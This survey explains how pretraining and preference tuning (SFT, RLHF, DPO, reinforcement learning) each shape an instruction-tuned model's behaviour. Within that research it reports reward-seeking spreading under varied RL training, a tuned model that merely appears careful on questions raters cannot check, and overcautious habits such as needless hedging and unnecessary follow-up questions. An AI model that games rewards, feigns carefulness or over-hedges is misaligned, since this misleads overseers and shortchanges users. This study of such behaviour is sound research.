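# Where the behaviour of instruction-tuned language models comes from: pretraining and preference fine-tuning compared

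## How an instruction-tuned model is trained, and what it means to ask where its behaviour comes from

An instruction-tuned language model is a text predictor that its developers have trained further so that it responds to requests as an assistant would. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models. The first stage of training, called pretraining, trains the model to predict the next piece of text across a huge collection of documents. The later stages, known together as post-training, use example answers, human judgements and automatically checked tasks to turn the predictor into an assistant. Researchers disagree about how much of the finished model's behaviour comes from each stage. The disagreement matters most for situations that post-training never covered, because developers have given the model no direct guidance for them and can only guess how its earlier training will make it behave.

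### From text predictor to assistant

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given some text, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. To generate an answer, a program draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. This is called sampling, and it means that one prompt can yield many different answers. Whoever runs the model can adjust the probabilities before each draw. *LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023), for instance, used a temperature of 0.7, which makes likely tokens even likelier, and drew only from the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to 90%.

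One prompt shows what the stages do. It comes from Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the OpenAI paper that introduced InstructGPT, an early instruction-tuned model. The prompt contains a short Python function that calculates binomial coefficients, and asks what the list C in it is for. The researchers gave it first to GPT-3, a base model, meaning one with pretraining but no tuning as an assistant. GPT-3 continued the text with four options labelled A to D, each proposing a different element of C whose value the list might store. As the next lines of an exam paper this is perfectly reasonable. On other draws GPT-3 did answer the question, about half the time. InstructGPT replied with a short explanation of how the function uses the list, not quite correct in its details but plainly an answer. (The researchers picked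 the prompt to illustrate the point; they did not pick the outputs.)

Several kinds of training separate these two models. Many developers now begin with midtraining, a shorter run of next-token prediction on selected documents, such as code, mathematics or very long texts. Midtraining on well-explained code would probably make a good explanation of the list C more likely, but the model would still be continuing a document.

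Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model on the same prediction task as before, but with different text. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors to write good answers to prompts, and trained GPT-3 to reproduce such answers on a set of about 13,000 prompts. After this kind of training, the model tends to respond to a question with an answer and is unlikely to produce the quiz options.

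Writing good answers is slow, and people can often recognise a better answer more easily than they can write one, so preference fine-tuning uses their judgements of answers the model has written. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), one version of this method, the contractors ranked between four and nine answers to the same prompt. For the list C, a contractor might rank an explanation of what the list holds at each step above one that only paraphrases the code. The researchers fitted a second network, the reward model, to these rankings so that it could score any answer. The difference between two scores represents the log odds that a person will prefer one answer to the other, so an answer that scores one point higher should be preferred about 73% of the time. The language model then produced new answers to about 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored them, and a reinforcement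 learning algorithm raised the probability of answers that scored well. A penalty limited how far the language model drifted from the SFT model.

That penalty rests on the KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. Suppose that only two continuations of the Python prompt were possible, an answer and a list of quiz options. A base model gives each a probability of 0.5, and a tuned model gives the answer 0.95 and the options 0.05. The KL divergence of the tuned model from the base model is the logarithm of the ratio between their probabilities, averaged over what the tuned model produces:

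0.95 × ln(0.95 / 0.5) + 0.05 × ln(0.05 / 0.5) ≈ 0.49

The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical, and it grows very large when the tuned model often produces text that the base model would almost never produce.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) achieves a similar result without a separate reward model. It takes pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected, and adjusts the language model directly to raise the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards replaces human judgement with a program that checks the result. For the Python example, such a program could run a corrected version of the function and test its output, but it could not easily grade an explanation in prose.

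Developers combine these methods differently from year to year. *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training* (Lambert, 2026) describes how the recipe has changed. InstructGPT used SFT, then a reward model, then reinforcement learning. Recipes from 2024 added more stages and verifiable rewards, and in 2025 DeepSeek R1 made large-scale reinforcement learning the main part of the recipe. In 2026 some developers train many specialist models and then merge their skills into one model. Findings about InstructGPT's recipe may therefore not hold for a current model.

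### How large each stage is

InstructGPT's later training stages used a small fraction of the compute that pretraining did. Ouyang and colleagues report that pretraining GPT-3 took 3,640 petaflop/s-days, each equal to a day of computing at a million billion operations per second. SFT took 4.9 and RLHF took 60, or about 0.13% and 1.6% of the pretraining figure. Yet the contractors preferred the tuned model's outputs to GPT-3's 85% of the time. They even preferred the outputs of a tuned model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) to those of the untuned GPT-3 with 175 billion.

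Some later models have roughly these proportions. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) lists 5,000 hours of post-training on graphics processors (GPUs), less than 0.2% of the 2.788 million total. That post-training also drew on reasoning ability from DeepSeek's separate R1 models, so the 5,000 hours probably understate the computation behind the result. In *EngGPT2* (2026), post-training accounts for about 4,000 of some 250,000 GPU-hours, or 1.6%, but only about 0.6% of the arithmetic, because the chips work far below capacity while a model is generating and testing answers. SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning for Olmo 3, a fully open model, took about nine days. According to *Olmo 3* (2025), pretraining still took most of the GPU-hours, but post-training and repeated evaluation used a "non-trivial share", partly because the team had to run each stage several times to find good settings.

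The balance looks very different at the largest companies. Lambert reproduces an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that pretraining falls from 67% to 7% of Anthropic and OpenAI's combined computing between the first quarter of 2024 and the last quarter of 2026, while post-training and reinforcement learning rise from 5% to 55%. The later quarters are projections. The estimate is also a poor guide to how computing is divided in training any one model, because it covers all of the two companies' computing, including experiments. Epoch AI, a research group, found that final training runs were a small part of research and development spending on compute at all three companies it examined.

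Some controlled evidence supports the growing use of reinforcement learning. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) fixed a total training budget and varied how it was split between pretraining and reinforcement learning. For a model of 20 million parameters, the best share for reinforcement learning rose from 5% at small budgets to 32% at large ones. Early reinforcement learning improved a weakly pretrained model too little to be worthwhile, but after enough pretraining, further pretraining brought diminishing returns. Commercial models are thousands of times larger, so the direction of the result is more informative than the percentages.

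A training stage's share of the compute need not match its share of the behaviour. InstructGPT's fine-tuning changed the model's behaviour a great deal with very little compute. Reinforcement learning that uses far more compute can greatly improve what a model achieves without any change to its pretraining. SemiAnalysis reports that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on GPT-4o's base model. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares GPT-4o with o3. Their pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts unseen text, was roughly the same, but GPT-4o's capability score was 127 and o3's was 149. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 also had nearly identical pretraining loss, and *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (Radar Digital, 2026) gives their scores on Anthropic's internal index as 130, 133 and 140.

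### What "comes from" can mean

To say that a behaviour comes from a certain stage may mean that the stage supplied the information the behaviour draws on. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, have given this idea a mathematical form. They define the complexity of a task T at performance δ, written C(T_δ), as the length of the shortest computer program that performs the task that well. A program that may also use a model's weights θ, the numbers that training has set, can usually be much shorter. The information the model contains about the task is the saving:

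I(T_δ; θ) = C(T_δ) − C(T_δ | θ)

A program written from scratch to solve school mathematics problems would have to include a way of understanding English, but one with access to a language model might need only a prompt or a small set of training examples.

Nobody can compute the shortest program exactly, so the researchers looked for short ones and treated their lengths as upper bounds. On some tasks, adding a 151-kilobyte program to the model was enough for strong performance. They also compared checkpoints from different points in training. Pretraining first made strong performance attainable, but reaching it in full typically took programs of megabytes to gigabytes. With post-trained weights, far shorter programs reached the same level. By this measure, post-training also adds information about a task to the weights, even where pretraining had already made the performance attainable.

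In another sense, a behaviour comes from a stage if changing that stage would change the behaviour. An experiment can test this by altering one stage and holding the others fixed. The same behaviour can depend on several stages, just as a cake depends on both the flour and the oven, and it then makes no sense to assign each stage a percentage of the behaviour so that the total is 100%.

People may also mean the stage that made a behaviour the default, that is, what the model ordinarily does without a carefully worded prompt.

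Where InstructGPT's answer about the list C came from depends on which meaning is used. The information about Python and binomial coefficients came overwhelmingly from pretraining, since code made up a tiny minority of the tuning data. The answer depended on both stages. Without code in pretraining, the model would presumably have lacked the knowledge to answer, and without tuning it would have answered only about half the time. Post-training made answering the default. Someone who credits pretraining and someone who credits tuning may therefore agree on every fact about the case.

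### Abilities and dispositions

An ability is something a model can do under favourable conditions, with a well-chosen prompt or several attempts. A disposition is what it tends to do under ordinary ones. GPT-3 had the ability to answer the Python question but lacked the disposition. It answered on half of its draws, so ten draws would include at least one attempt at an answer with a probability above 99.9%. Ouyang and colleagues also found that it could handle questions about code if they prompted it more carefully.

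Their measurements of toxic language show the same gap. When the prompt asked for respectful text, InstructGPT produced less toxic output than GPT-3. Without that request the advantage disappeared, and when the prompt asked for toxic text, InstructGPT's output was much more toxic than GPT-3's. Tuning had strengthened the model's disposition to follow instructions, including bad ones, without removing its ability to write abuse.

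Some of a model's habits may come from a few lines in the instructions given to the contractors who labelled its training data. When InstructGPT was asked what happens if a cannonball is fired at a pumpkin at high speed, its answer began by stating that no accurate prediction was possible, and only later mentioned that the pumpkin might be obliterated. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that such hedging arose partly because they told contractors to reward epistemic humility, and the reward model learned this preference. They did not test this by retraining with other instructions. If they are right, the model learned cautious phrases in pretraining but got the habit of using them on easy questions from the preference data. Evidence that fine-tuning adds little knowledge would not count against this explanation, because it concerns a habit rather than knowledge.

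### The main positions

The superficial alignment hypothesis of Zhou and colleagues is that a model's knowledge and capabilities are "learnt almost entirely during pretraining", and that alignment, their term for the tuning that follows, teaches the model "which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users". They inferred that a rather small set of examples should be enough to tune a model, and tested this with 1,000.

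Another view is that tuning selects a character. Pretraining on text by and about many people leaves a model able to simulate many personas, and post-training makes one of them, the assistant, the persona it usually adopts. The persona selection model, a developed version of this view, implies that the assistant's behaviour in unfamiliar situations will follow what the model learned about similar characters in pretraining.

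Other researchers hold that post-training teaches new things. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes reinforcement learning as the stage that teaches models to solve science problems and write code, as well as to be helpful, honest and harmless. Vergara-Browne and colleagues review critics of the superficial alignment hypothesis, some of whom point out that performance on many tasks levels off only after a significant amount of fine-tuning and conclude that the hypothesis is at best incomplete.

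## What the mathematics of preference tuning says about the pretrained model

Because RLHF penalises drift from the starting model, a formula based on that model's probabilities and the rewards gives exactly the answers an ideal run of preference fine-tuning would produce. This formula is probably the clearest theoretical reason to expect a tuned model to inherit a great deal from the starting model. But it covers one prompt at a time, so it predicts almost nothing about behaviour on unfamiliar prompts. Several newer theories address that behaviour.

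### The objective and its optimum

Take a single prompt. Write π₀(y) for the probability that the starting model gives to an answer y, π(y) for the probability after tuning, and r(y) for the reward. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, state the aim of RLHF as making this quantity as large as possible:

J(π) = E_π[r(y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

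The first term is the average reward of the tuned model's answers. The second is the tuned model's KL divergence from the starting model, multiplied by β, a positive number that the developers choose. A larger β means a larger penalty for diverging from the starting model.

If β were zero, the best strategy would be to always give the highest-scoring answer, which Korbak and colleagues call distribution collapse. Even a perfect reward function would not prevent it, because giving any probability to the second-best answer lowers the average reward. Researchers who trained models on reward alone, in tasks from translation to story generation, had already seen the text become less fluent and less varied.

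With the penalty in place, the optimum is

π*(y) = π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is the sum of π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β) over all possible answers, which makes the probabilities add up to one. The proof is short. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives r(y) = β ln π*(y) − β ln π₀(y) + β ln Z. Put this in place of r(y) in the objective, and the terms containing π₀ cancel:

J(π) = β ln Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*)

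The first term does not depend on π, and the KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when π equals π*, so π* maximizes J. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives this proof and describes it as mathematically the same as the argument that justifies variational inference, a standard way of approximating probability distributions that are hard to compute directly.

To illustrate the formula with invented numbers, suppose the Python prompt about the list C has only three possible continuations: a list of quiz options, a vague explanation and a full, correct explanation.

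| Answer | Starting probability | Reward | Optimum at β = 0.5 | Optimum at β = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiz options | 0.60 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.00 |
| Vague explanation | 0.39 | 1 | 0.72 | 0.21 |
| Full explanation | 0.01 | 2 | 0.14 | 0.79 |

For β = 0.5, the formula multiplies the starting probabilities by e⁰ = 1, e² ≈ 7.4 and e⁴ ≈ 54.6. The products are 0.60, 2.88 and 0.55, and dividing each by their sum, 4.03, gives the fourth column. The vague explanation ends up the most likely, even though the full one has twice the reward, because the vague one was 39 times as likely as the full one at the start. The full explanation becomes more likely than the vague one only when β falls below about 0.27. Lowering β also increases the KL divergence from the starting model, from about 0.6 at β = 0.5 to 3.3 at β = 0.2.

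The ratio between any two answers makes the role of the starting model easier to see:

π*(a) / π*(b) = [π₀(a) / π₀(b)] · exp((r(a) − r(b)) / β)

An answer that starts out k times rarer than another needs a reward advantage of β ln k to become equally likely, and this grows slowly with k. At β = 0.2, an answer a million times rarer needs an advantage of about 2.8 points, which on the reward scale used for InstructGPT means that people would prefer it about 94% of the time. In principle, a clear and consistent preference can therefore overturn a very strong initial tendency. But an answer that starts with zero probability stays at zero whatever its reward.

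### Tuning as a Bayesian update

Bayes' rule revises a belief by multiplying the prior probability of each possibility by how well it fits the new evidence, then rescaling so that the total is one. The optimum above has the same form, so Korbak and colleagues treat the starting model as the prior, exp(r(y)/β) as the evidence and the ideal tuned model as the posterior. In this view, reinforcement learning approximates the posterior with a neural network.

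Suppose a developer wants a chatbot that never swears but is otherwise unchanged. The posterior gives probability zero to every answer that contains a swear word and keeps the relative probabilities of all the others. A program could produce the same distribution without any training by sampling from the original model until it gets an answer without swearing. Graded rewards work similarly if the program keeps each answer with a probability proportional to exp(r(y)/β). For a single prompt, then, selecting among the starting model's own answers could match an ideal run of RLHF, given enough samples. This is a strong form of the claim that preference tuning elicits behaviour that is already there.

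The Bayesian reading also separates two kinds of failure. Developers may define the wrong target, for instance because the reward model is a poor measure of what people want, or training may fail to reach the target they defined. The reading is less helpful in other respects. Updating on real observations should make a belief more accurate, but the "evidence" here is a preference whose strength the developers choose, so the posterior is not guaranteed to be more accurate than the prior. Korbak and colleagues also concede that their account does not explain why average reward in RLHF experiments rises roughly in line with the square root of the KL divergence.

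DPO rests on the same formula, used in reverse. Solved for the reward, the formula gives r(y) = β ln(π*(y)/π₀(y)) + β ln Z. Nobody can compute Z for a real language model, because it is a sum over every possible answer, but it is the same for all answers to one prompt and so disappears when one reward is subtracted from another:

r(a) − r(b) = β ln(π*(a)/π₀(a)) − β ln(π*(b)/π₀(b))

In the example with β = 0.5, tuning multiplied the probability of the vague explanation by about 1.85 and that of the quiz options by 0.25. The logarithms of those numbers differ by 2, and multiplying by β gives 1, the difference between the two rewards. Since a reward difference represents the log odds that people prefer one answer to the other, DPO can fit the right-hand side of the equation directly to human comparisons. The language model's probabilities, measured against the starting model's, take the place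 of a reward model. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) lists DPO among the methods that at their core address the same optimisation problem as RLHF.

### How much selection a KL divergence stands for

A KL divergence of 3.3 is hard to interpret by itself, but it can be compared with the divergence produced by a simpler method, best-of-n sampling. In this method, a program draws n answers from the starting model, scores them and keeps the best. The model's weights don't change, but the selected answers follow a new distribution, and its KL divergence from the original measures how strongly the program selects. Beirami and colleagues proved that this divergence is at most ln n − (n − 1)/n, which many papers had stated as its exact value.

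For n = 100, the limit is about 3.6. In the Python prompt example, choosing the best of 100 samples would produce the full explanation about 63% of the time, the chance that an answer with a probability of 0.01 turns up at least once. The true KL divergence is then about 2.6, well under the limit. The gap can be much wider. Beirami and colleagues show that when a model has only two equally likely answers, the divergence can never exceed ln 2, or about 0.69, while the limit grows indefinitely as n rises. The limit is closest to the true divergence when every answer is very improbable, as is usual with long texts, and n is not too large.

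Because the limit grows with the logarithm of n, a modest KL divergence can result from strong selection. Spread over an answer of 500 tokens, a divergence of 3.6 is less than 0.01 per token. A tuned model can therefore look almost unchanged from one token to the next and still routinely give answers that the starting model would have produced once in a hundred attempts. A small KL divergence is good evidence that tuning has stayed within the starting model's range, but users may still notice a large difference.

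### Where real training departs from the formula

The starting model in the formula is usually the SFT model rather than the base model, as it was for InstructGPT, so the probabilities that RLHF reweights already include whatever SFT taught. SFT itself has no similar term to keep the model close to the base model. At its theoretical optimum, the model reproduces the distribution of the examples, whatever the base model preferred. In practice, SFT is far too brief and uses too few examples to reach that optimum, so the base model still matters a great deal. This is because of how networks learn from limited data, and it does not follow from the RLHF formula.

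A language model almost never gives an answer a probability of exactly zero, so the rule that a zero probability stays at zero seldom applies. The more important limit is that reinforcement learning can reward only the answers it samples. If an answer has a probability of one in a million, 100,000 samples for the same prompt have less than a 10% chance of including it, so training will probably miss it even if the optimum gives it a high probability.

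Developers sometimes get round this by changing the starting model. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), on the company's first open-weight model, describes training the model to abstain from factual questions it could not answer reliably. The model rarely abstained at first, and the team reasoned that the behaviour had to be present before reinforcement learning could strengthen it. They therefore ran SFT on examples that were about two thirds abstentions and one third correct answers. Reinforcement learning then gave 1 point for a correct answer, 0.5 for abstaining and 0 for a wrong answer, so answering had a higher expected reward than abstaining only when the model was more likely to be right than wrong. Confident errors fell, while accuracy stayed roughly stable on questions the model could already answer. The team says the training changes when the model answers and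 adds no new facts. In this case, the knowledge came from earlier training, SFT made abstention common enough to reinforce, and reinforcement learning taught the model to abstain where its knowledge was unreliable.

Real training also stops before it reaches the optimum, and the KL penalty may have little effect. In *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), Hubinger and colleagues observe that an explicit penalty often makes little difference compared with stopping training once the model has drifted a chosen distance. They also cite a finding that, for the same amount of drift, the penalty leads to a higher reward-model score but no improvement in what people actually want. Some training recipes omit the penalty.

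If training stops early, the path matters as well as the destination. Reflection AI uses an equation from population genetics to predict that path. Let p be the share of sampled answers that show some behaviour, L its log odds, and g the reward advantage of answers that show it over those that do not, measured in standard deviations among answers to the same prompt. Then

dL/dt ≈ 2κη · g · p(1 − p)

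where κη is a constant of the training recipe. A behaviour with a positive advantage spreads, one with a negative advantage shrinks, and one that makes no difference to the reward stays about as common as it was after SFT. The starting frequency also sets the speed. Since p(1 − p) is about 0.01 for a behaviour found in 1% of answers and 0.25 for one found in half of them, the rare behaviour begins to spread some 25 times more slowly at the same advantage. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* describes a similar effect as "rich-get-richer".

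Reflection AI fitted the constant on one training run and used a matching equation for the reward itself to predict gains across 318 runs. The predictions correlated with the actual gains at 0.79. The correlation was 0.46 when the predictions used only the pass@k ceiling, which is roughly the best score that repeated sampling from the SFT model could reach. The behaviour equation also predicted, from measurements taken before reinforcement learning began, whether a misbehaviour would grow or shrink under different reward functions. The company concluded that the SFT model predicts behaviour relevant to alignment, but that reinforcement learning can dramatically change how common such behaviour is. This roughly matches the theory, which implies that the starting model has most influence over habits that the reward ignores, and least over habits that were already fairly common and that the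 reward strongly favours or penalises.

### Why the formula is silent about new prompts

The optimum for a prompt depends only on the starting probabilities and rewards of answers to that prompt, so theorists can solve the problem for each prompt separately. In practice, as Beirami and colleagues point out, developers can only optimise an average over some set of prompts. The objective is therefore the same whether the model answers a prompt outside that set sensibly or absurdly.

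A network uses the same weights to produce all its answers, so an update that improves one will usually alter others. For example, Reflection AI trained its model on tasks with a simulated user who sometimes left out necessary information at the start. The model learned to ask follow-up questions, but then began asking unnecessary ones in ordinary conversations. No one could have predicted from the formula how far this habit would spread, and the team had to add penalties for unnecessary questions elsewhere in training.

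Suppose a base model answers both medical and financial questions cautiously 20% of the time, and preference tuning on medical questions raises this to 95% for medical questions. The network might have become more cautious in general, which would change its financial advice too. Or it might have learned to link caution with medicine, which would leave financial advice at 20%. Both networks would have the same reward and the same KL divergence on the training prompts, so predicting which one training will produce requires a theory of how training generalises.

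### The conditioning hypothesis

One such theory, the RLHF conditioning hypothesis, takes the Bayesian reading further. The hypothesis, which Hubinger and colleagues discuss in *Conditioning Predictive Models*, is that a model tuned with RLHF behaves like the pretrained predictor conditioned on some additional fact. A base model given the opening of a medical journal continues in that style. On this view, RLHF has a similar effect without visible text, so the model answers as if every prompt appeared in a document where, say, a helpful and careful expert replies to questions.

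Because the condition applies to every prompt, the tuned model should respond to prompts that tuning never covered in whatever way the base model predicts such an expert would. Pretraining would then determine most of the behaviour in new situations, and the preference data would mainly pick out the condition. The persona selection model is a closely related claim about characters.

The mathematics only partly supports the hypothesis that preference tuning conditions the pretrained model. It shows that the ideal answers to one prompt are a reweighting of the starting model's answers, but not that a single condition explains the reweighting on all prompts. The training data may also fit several conditions equally well. For example, a careful expert and a writer who wants to appear careful would often give the same answers to questions that raters can check, but might differ sharply on questions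 that raters cannot. The size of the update also depends on β, the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting model. A strong penalty makes the update on the reward modest, and weakening it brings the update closer to treating the reward as absolute truth. Hubinger and colleagues count this in favour of penalties, because the conditions developers usually want do not call for the model to maximise its reward. The hypothesis becomes less plausible as training gets longer and moves the model further from anything the base model would have predicted. The main rival hypothesis is that such training produces a system that pursues goals of its own.

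### RL's Razor

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) measured how training a model on one task affects its performance on others. They compared SFT with reinforcement learning on mathematics, chemistry questions and the use of software tools, starting from Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct, a small instruction-tuned model. For reinforcement learning, they rewarded only success and used no KL penalty. They trained dozens of models with each method, varying the settings, and tested them on six unrelated benchmarks, including tests of common sense, general knowledge and programming.

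As reinforcement learning improved the models at the new task, their scores on the other benchmarks barely changed. SFT reached similar performance on the new task only with substantial losses on the other benchmarks, and these were most severe when the new task was mathematics. The best predictor of the losses was the KL divergence between the original and tuned models, measured on the new task alone. It explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small image-recognition experiment, where the researchers could run many controlled comparisons, and 71% in the language models.

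Reinforcement learning drifted less because it trained on answers the model had just produced. A simplified version that used only the model's own correct answers, without penalising wrong ones, behaved similarly. SimPO, a relative of DPO that learns from fixed pairs of good and bad answers, behaved more like SFT. So although DPO and RLHF share an optimum in theory, training on fixed answers may well produce a different model. Shenfeld and colleagues did not test DPO itself.

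They also proved that, under certain conditions, reinforcement learning with a pass-or-fail reward converges to the successful solution with the smallest KL divergence from the starting model. This result connects to the formula for RLHF, whose optimum under such a reward approaches the starting distribution with all the failures removed as β shrinks towards zero. Suppose that both explanations of the list C count as a pass. Their probabilities of 0.39 and 0.01 become 0.975 and 0.025, and the KL divergence is about 0.9. SFT on examples that contain only the full explanation would push its probability towards 1, with a KL divergence of up to 4.6. Both models pass every time, but in the first the vague explanation is still 39 times as likely as the full one, as it was in the starting model. Reinforcement learning may therefore preserve the starting model's tendencies wherever the reward does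 not distinguish between them, even without a KL penalty.

The theorem assumes that the family of models is convex, which is not generally true of neural networks. The experiments are also small by current standards, and they measure lost abilities rather than changed dispositions. A KL divergence is a single number, so it may indicate how much other behaviour has changed but not in what direction. The team also tested distillation, using SFT on answers from a model already trained with reinforcement learning, and found that it preserved old abilities about as well as the reinforcement learning itself. That suggests that the answers a model learns from matter more than the algorithm. As the researchers acknowledge, nobody knows why drift on one task should damage performance on another.

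### Varied training and general strategies

Current models go through reinforcement learning in many environments, which are tasks with their own rules and scoring. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, presents Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for measuring the separate training pressures that make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning. The paper predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments. One such strategy is reward-seeking, in which a model works out what will score well and does that.

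Variety might have this effect because it reduces practice of tricks that work in only one environment. Suppose a developer runs 10,000 training attempts, divided evenly among the environments. The model can practise such a trick up to 1,000 times if there are ten environments, but at most ten times if there are 1,000. A strategy that works everywhere can gain from all 10,000 attempts in either case, provided that what the model learns in one environment carries over to the rest.

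*Physics of RL*, an earlier essay, presents a separate model of the same problem. Each attempt uses either reward-seeking reasoning or a skill specific to the environment, and success makes the chosen approach more likely in that environment and, to a lesser degree, in similar ones. In a single environment, reward-seeking takes over if it starts with an advantage that the local skill does not erase too quickly, or if it improves much faster. Adding environments favours reward-seeking, as long as it gives some advantage on average and transfers at least as well as the local skills do. The rarer reward-seeking is in the starting model, the more varied the environments must be for it to take over. On logarithmic scales, the boundary is roughly a straight line. In this model, enough variety can compensate for any low starting probability, so a low probability is not a permanent safeguard.

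The essay's author calls several of the assumptions unrealistic, including the assumption that practice at a task does nothing to improve reward-seeking on the same task. One commenter objected that reward-seeking might depend on local skills and add overhead, in which case training would have little reason to favour it. Other strategies are also useful across many environments. Arithmetic is one, and careful attention to what a user wants might be another if developers design the rewards well. Which of these strategies spreads would depend on how often the starting model already uses each one, how much reward it earns and how readily it transfers. The author proposes measuring those quantities directly by using SFT to make reward-seeking reasoning more common in a model, then training copies of it on one environment or on many.

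## Comparing the outputs of base models and tuned models

If preference tuning mostly reweights answers that the base model could already give, the base model should be able to produce much of what its tuned version produces. Researchers can easily test this when a developer releases both versions. Some have tried to get assistant-like answers from a base model by prompting alone, and others have measured how probable the tuned model's answers are under the base model. The two versions are very similar on ordinary questions, but it is easy to conclude too much from this.

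### Prompting a base model to act as an assistant

Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, turned base models into rough assistants by placing 14 invented conversations, totalling about 4,600 words, before the user's question. After 14 helpful replies, the most likely continuation is another helpful reply. Two of the researchers had written the conversations without designing them for any test. None of the conversations showed the assistant refusing a dangerous request or resisting manipulation, yet the prompted models often avoided harmful behaviour. This suggests that the models had learned from pretraining text which other traits usually go with being polite and helpful.

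Askell and colleagues tested the prompt on models with 13 million to 52 billion parameters. It made the models better at choosing the more helpful, honest or harmless of two answers, and their accuracy rose faster with size when they had the prompt. It often made small models worse at tasks such as coding, but did little or no harm to the largest ones. The researchers still doubted that prompting would be enough. They worried that a prompted model would imitate an honest person rather than be honest about itself, for example by implying that it could book a flight.

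Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, used a much shorter prompt called URIAL. It opens with a description of a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, followed by three questions with carefully written answers. In one, someone asks for common types of renewable energy. In another, a detective asks how to get a confession without violating the suspect's rights, and in the third, someone asks for the best way to torture a friend who stole money. The answers open warmly, list numbered points where that makes sense and close with a short summary. The answer to the torture question offers sympathy, makes the ethical problem clear and suggests better options. The whole prompt is 1,011 tokens long and stays the same whatever the user asks.

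Lin and colleagues tested it on 800 ordinary instructions and 200 harmful ones. GPT-4 scored the answers to the ordinary instructions from 1 to 5 for qualities such as helpfulness and factual accuracy, and ChatGPT scored the answers to the harmful ones for safety. The table gives the average scores.

| Base model | Simple question template | URIAL | Tuned by its developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 2.90 | 4.33 | 4.47 |
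| Mistral 7B | not given | 4.63 | 4.44 |
| Llama 2 70B | 3.33 | 4.74 | 4.67 |

For the two stronger base models, a fixed prompt did slightly better than the developer's own tuning. The largest change was in safety, where Llama 2 70B rose from 1.50 to 4.96. It still scored 4.88 when the researchers removed every example except the one about renewable energy, though the opening description still included an instruction to behave safely. The style of the examples mattered a great deal, and Llama 2 7B averaged only 3.18 with plainly written examples and no description. Some of that difference may reflect the judge's preference for longer answers, since the plain examples also led to answers less than half as long.

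The prompt also depended on post-training. Lin and colleagues took the description from one written for the tuned version of Llama 2, and adopted the numbered lists after noticing that ChatGPT and similar models often used them. Their results show that a base model can act on a good description of an assistant, but not that pretraining would have led anyone to that description.

Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024) tested URIAL on more models in *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?*, using MT-Bench, a benchmark that scores two-turn conversations from 1 to 10. Two models that Lin and colleagues had also used again scored almost as well with URIAL as after tuning. Llama 2 70B scored 7.11 with URIAL and 7.20 after tuning, and the first version of Mistral 7B scored 6.67 and 6.85. The gap was much wider for newer and stronger models. Llama 3 70B scored 6.40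 with URIAL and 8.74 after tuning. The GPT-4 base model, which OpenAI let the researchers use, scored 6.50 with URIAL, and the tuned GPT-4 of March 2023 scored 8.99.

Most of the gap between the prompted base version of GPT-4 and the tuned version came in the second turn, when the user asks a follow-up question. The base model scored 5.04 and the tuned model 9.03 in that turn, compared with 7.96 and 8.96 in the first. URIAL's examples contain no follow-up questions, which probably explains part of the gap. When Zhao and colleagues added second turns to the examples, the base Llama 3.1 8B's follow-up score rose from 5.31 to 6.44, still below the tuned model's 7.73. Adding more single-turn examples raised first-turn scores, but the gains levelled off after 10 to 30 examples.

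They also found that URIAL owed some of its success to how Lin and colleagues generated text, which was by always taking the most probable token and penalising repetition. Under those settings, the second version of Mistral 7B scored 6.61 in the first turn with no examples and 7.00 with URIAL. More random sampling made the base model's answers much worse but barely affected the tuned model's. This suggests that the base model's most probable answer was often decent but its typical answer was not. Tuning made decent answers typical, so it changed how the model tended to answer even where the model could already answer well.

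### Ranking the tuned model's tokens under the base model

Lin and colleagues also compared the two versions token by token. Their procedure has three steps:

1. The tuned model answers a question, always taking its most probable token.
2. At each position in the answer, the researchers give the base model the question and everything the tuned model has written so far.
3. They rank the base model's possible next tokens by probability and look up the rank of the token that the tuned model actually chose.

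They call a position unshifted if that token ranks first under the base model, marginal if it ranks second or third, and shifted if it ranks lower. Over 1,000 questions, 77.7% of positions were unshifted, 14.5% marginal and 7.8% shifted. (For three pairs of models with about 7 billion parameters, Lin and colleagues give shifted shares of 5% to 7%, slightly lower than those averages imply.)

The shifted tokens mostly related to style and caution. Common examples included "Thank", "Here", "However", "cannot", "sorry" and the first part of "Remember". Words that carried the facts of an answer were usually unshifted. In one example, the answer to a question was "Chihuahua", and the base model ranked that word first, as it did most of the details about the dog's size. The differences were largest at the start of an answer and shrank as it went on. Lin and colleagues concluded that tuning mainly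 teaches the language style of an assistant and that the knowledge comes from the base model.

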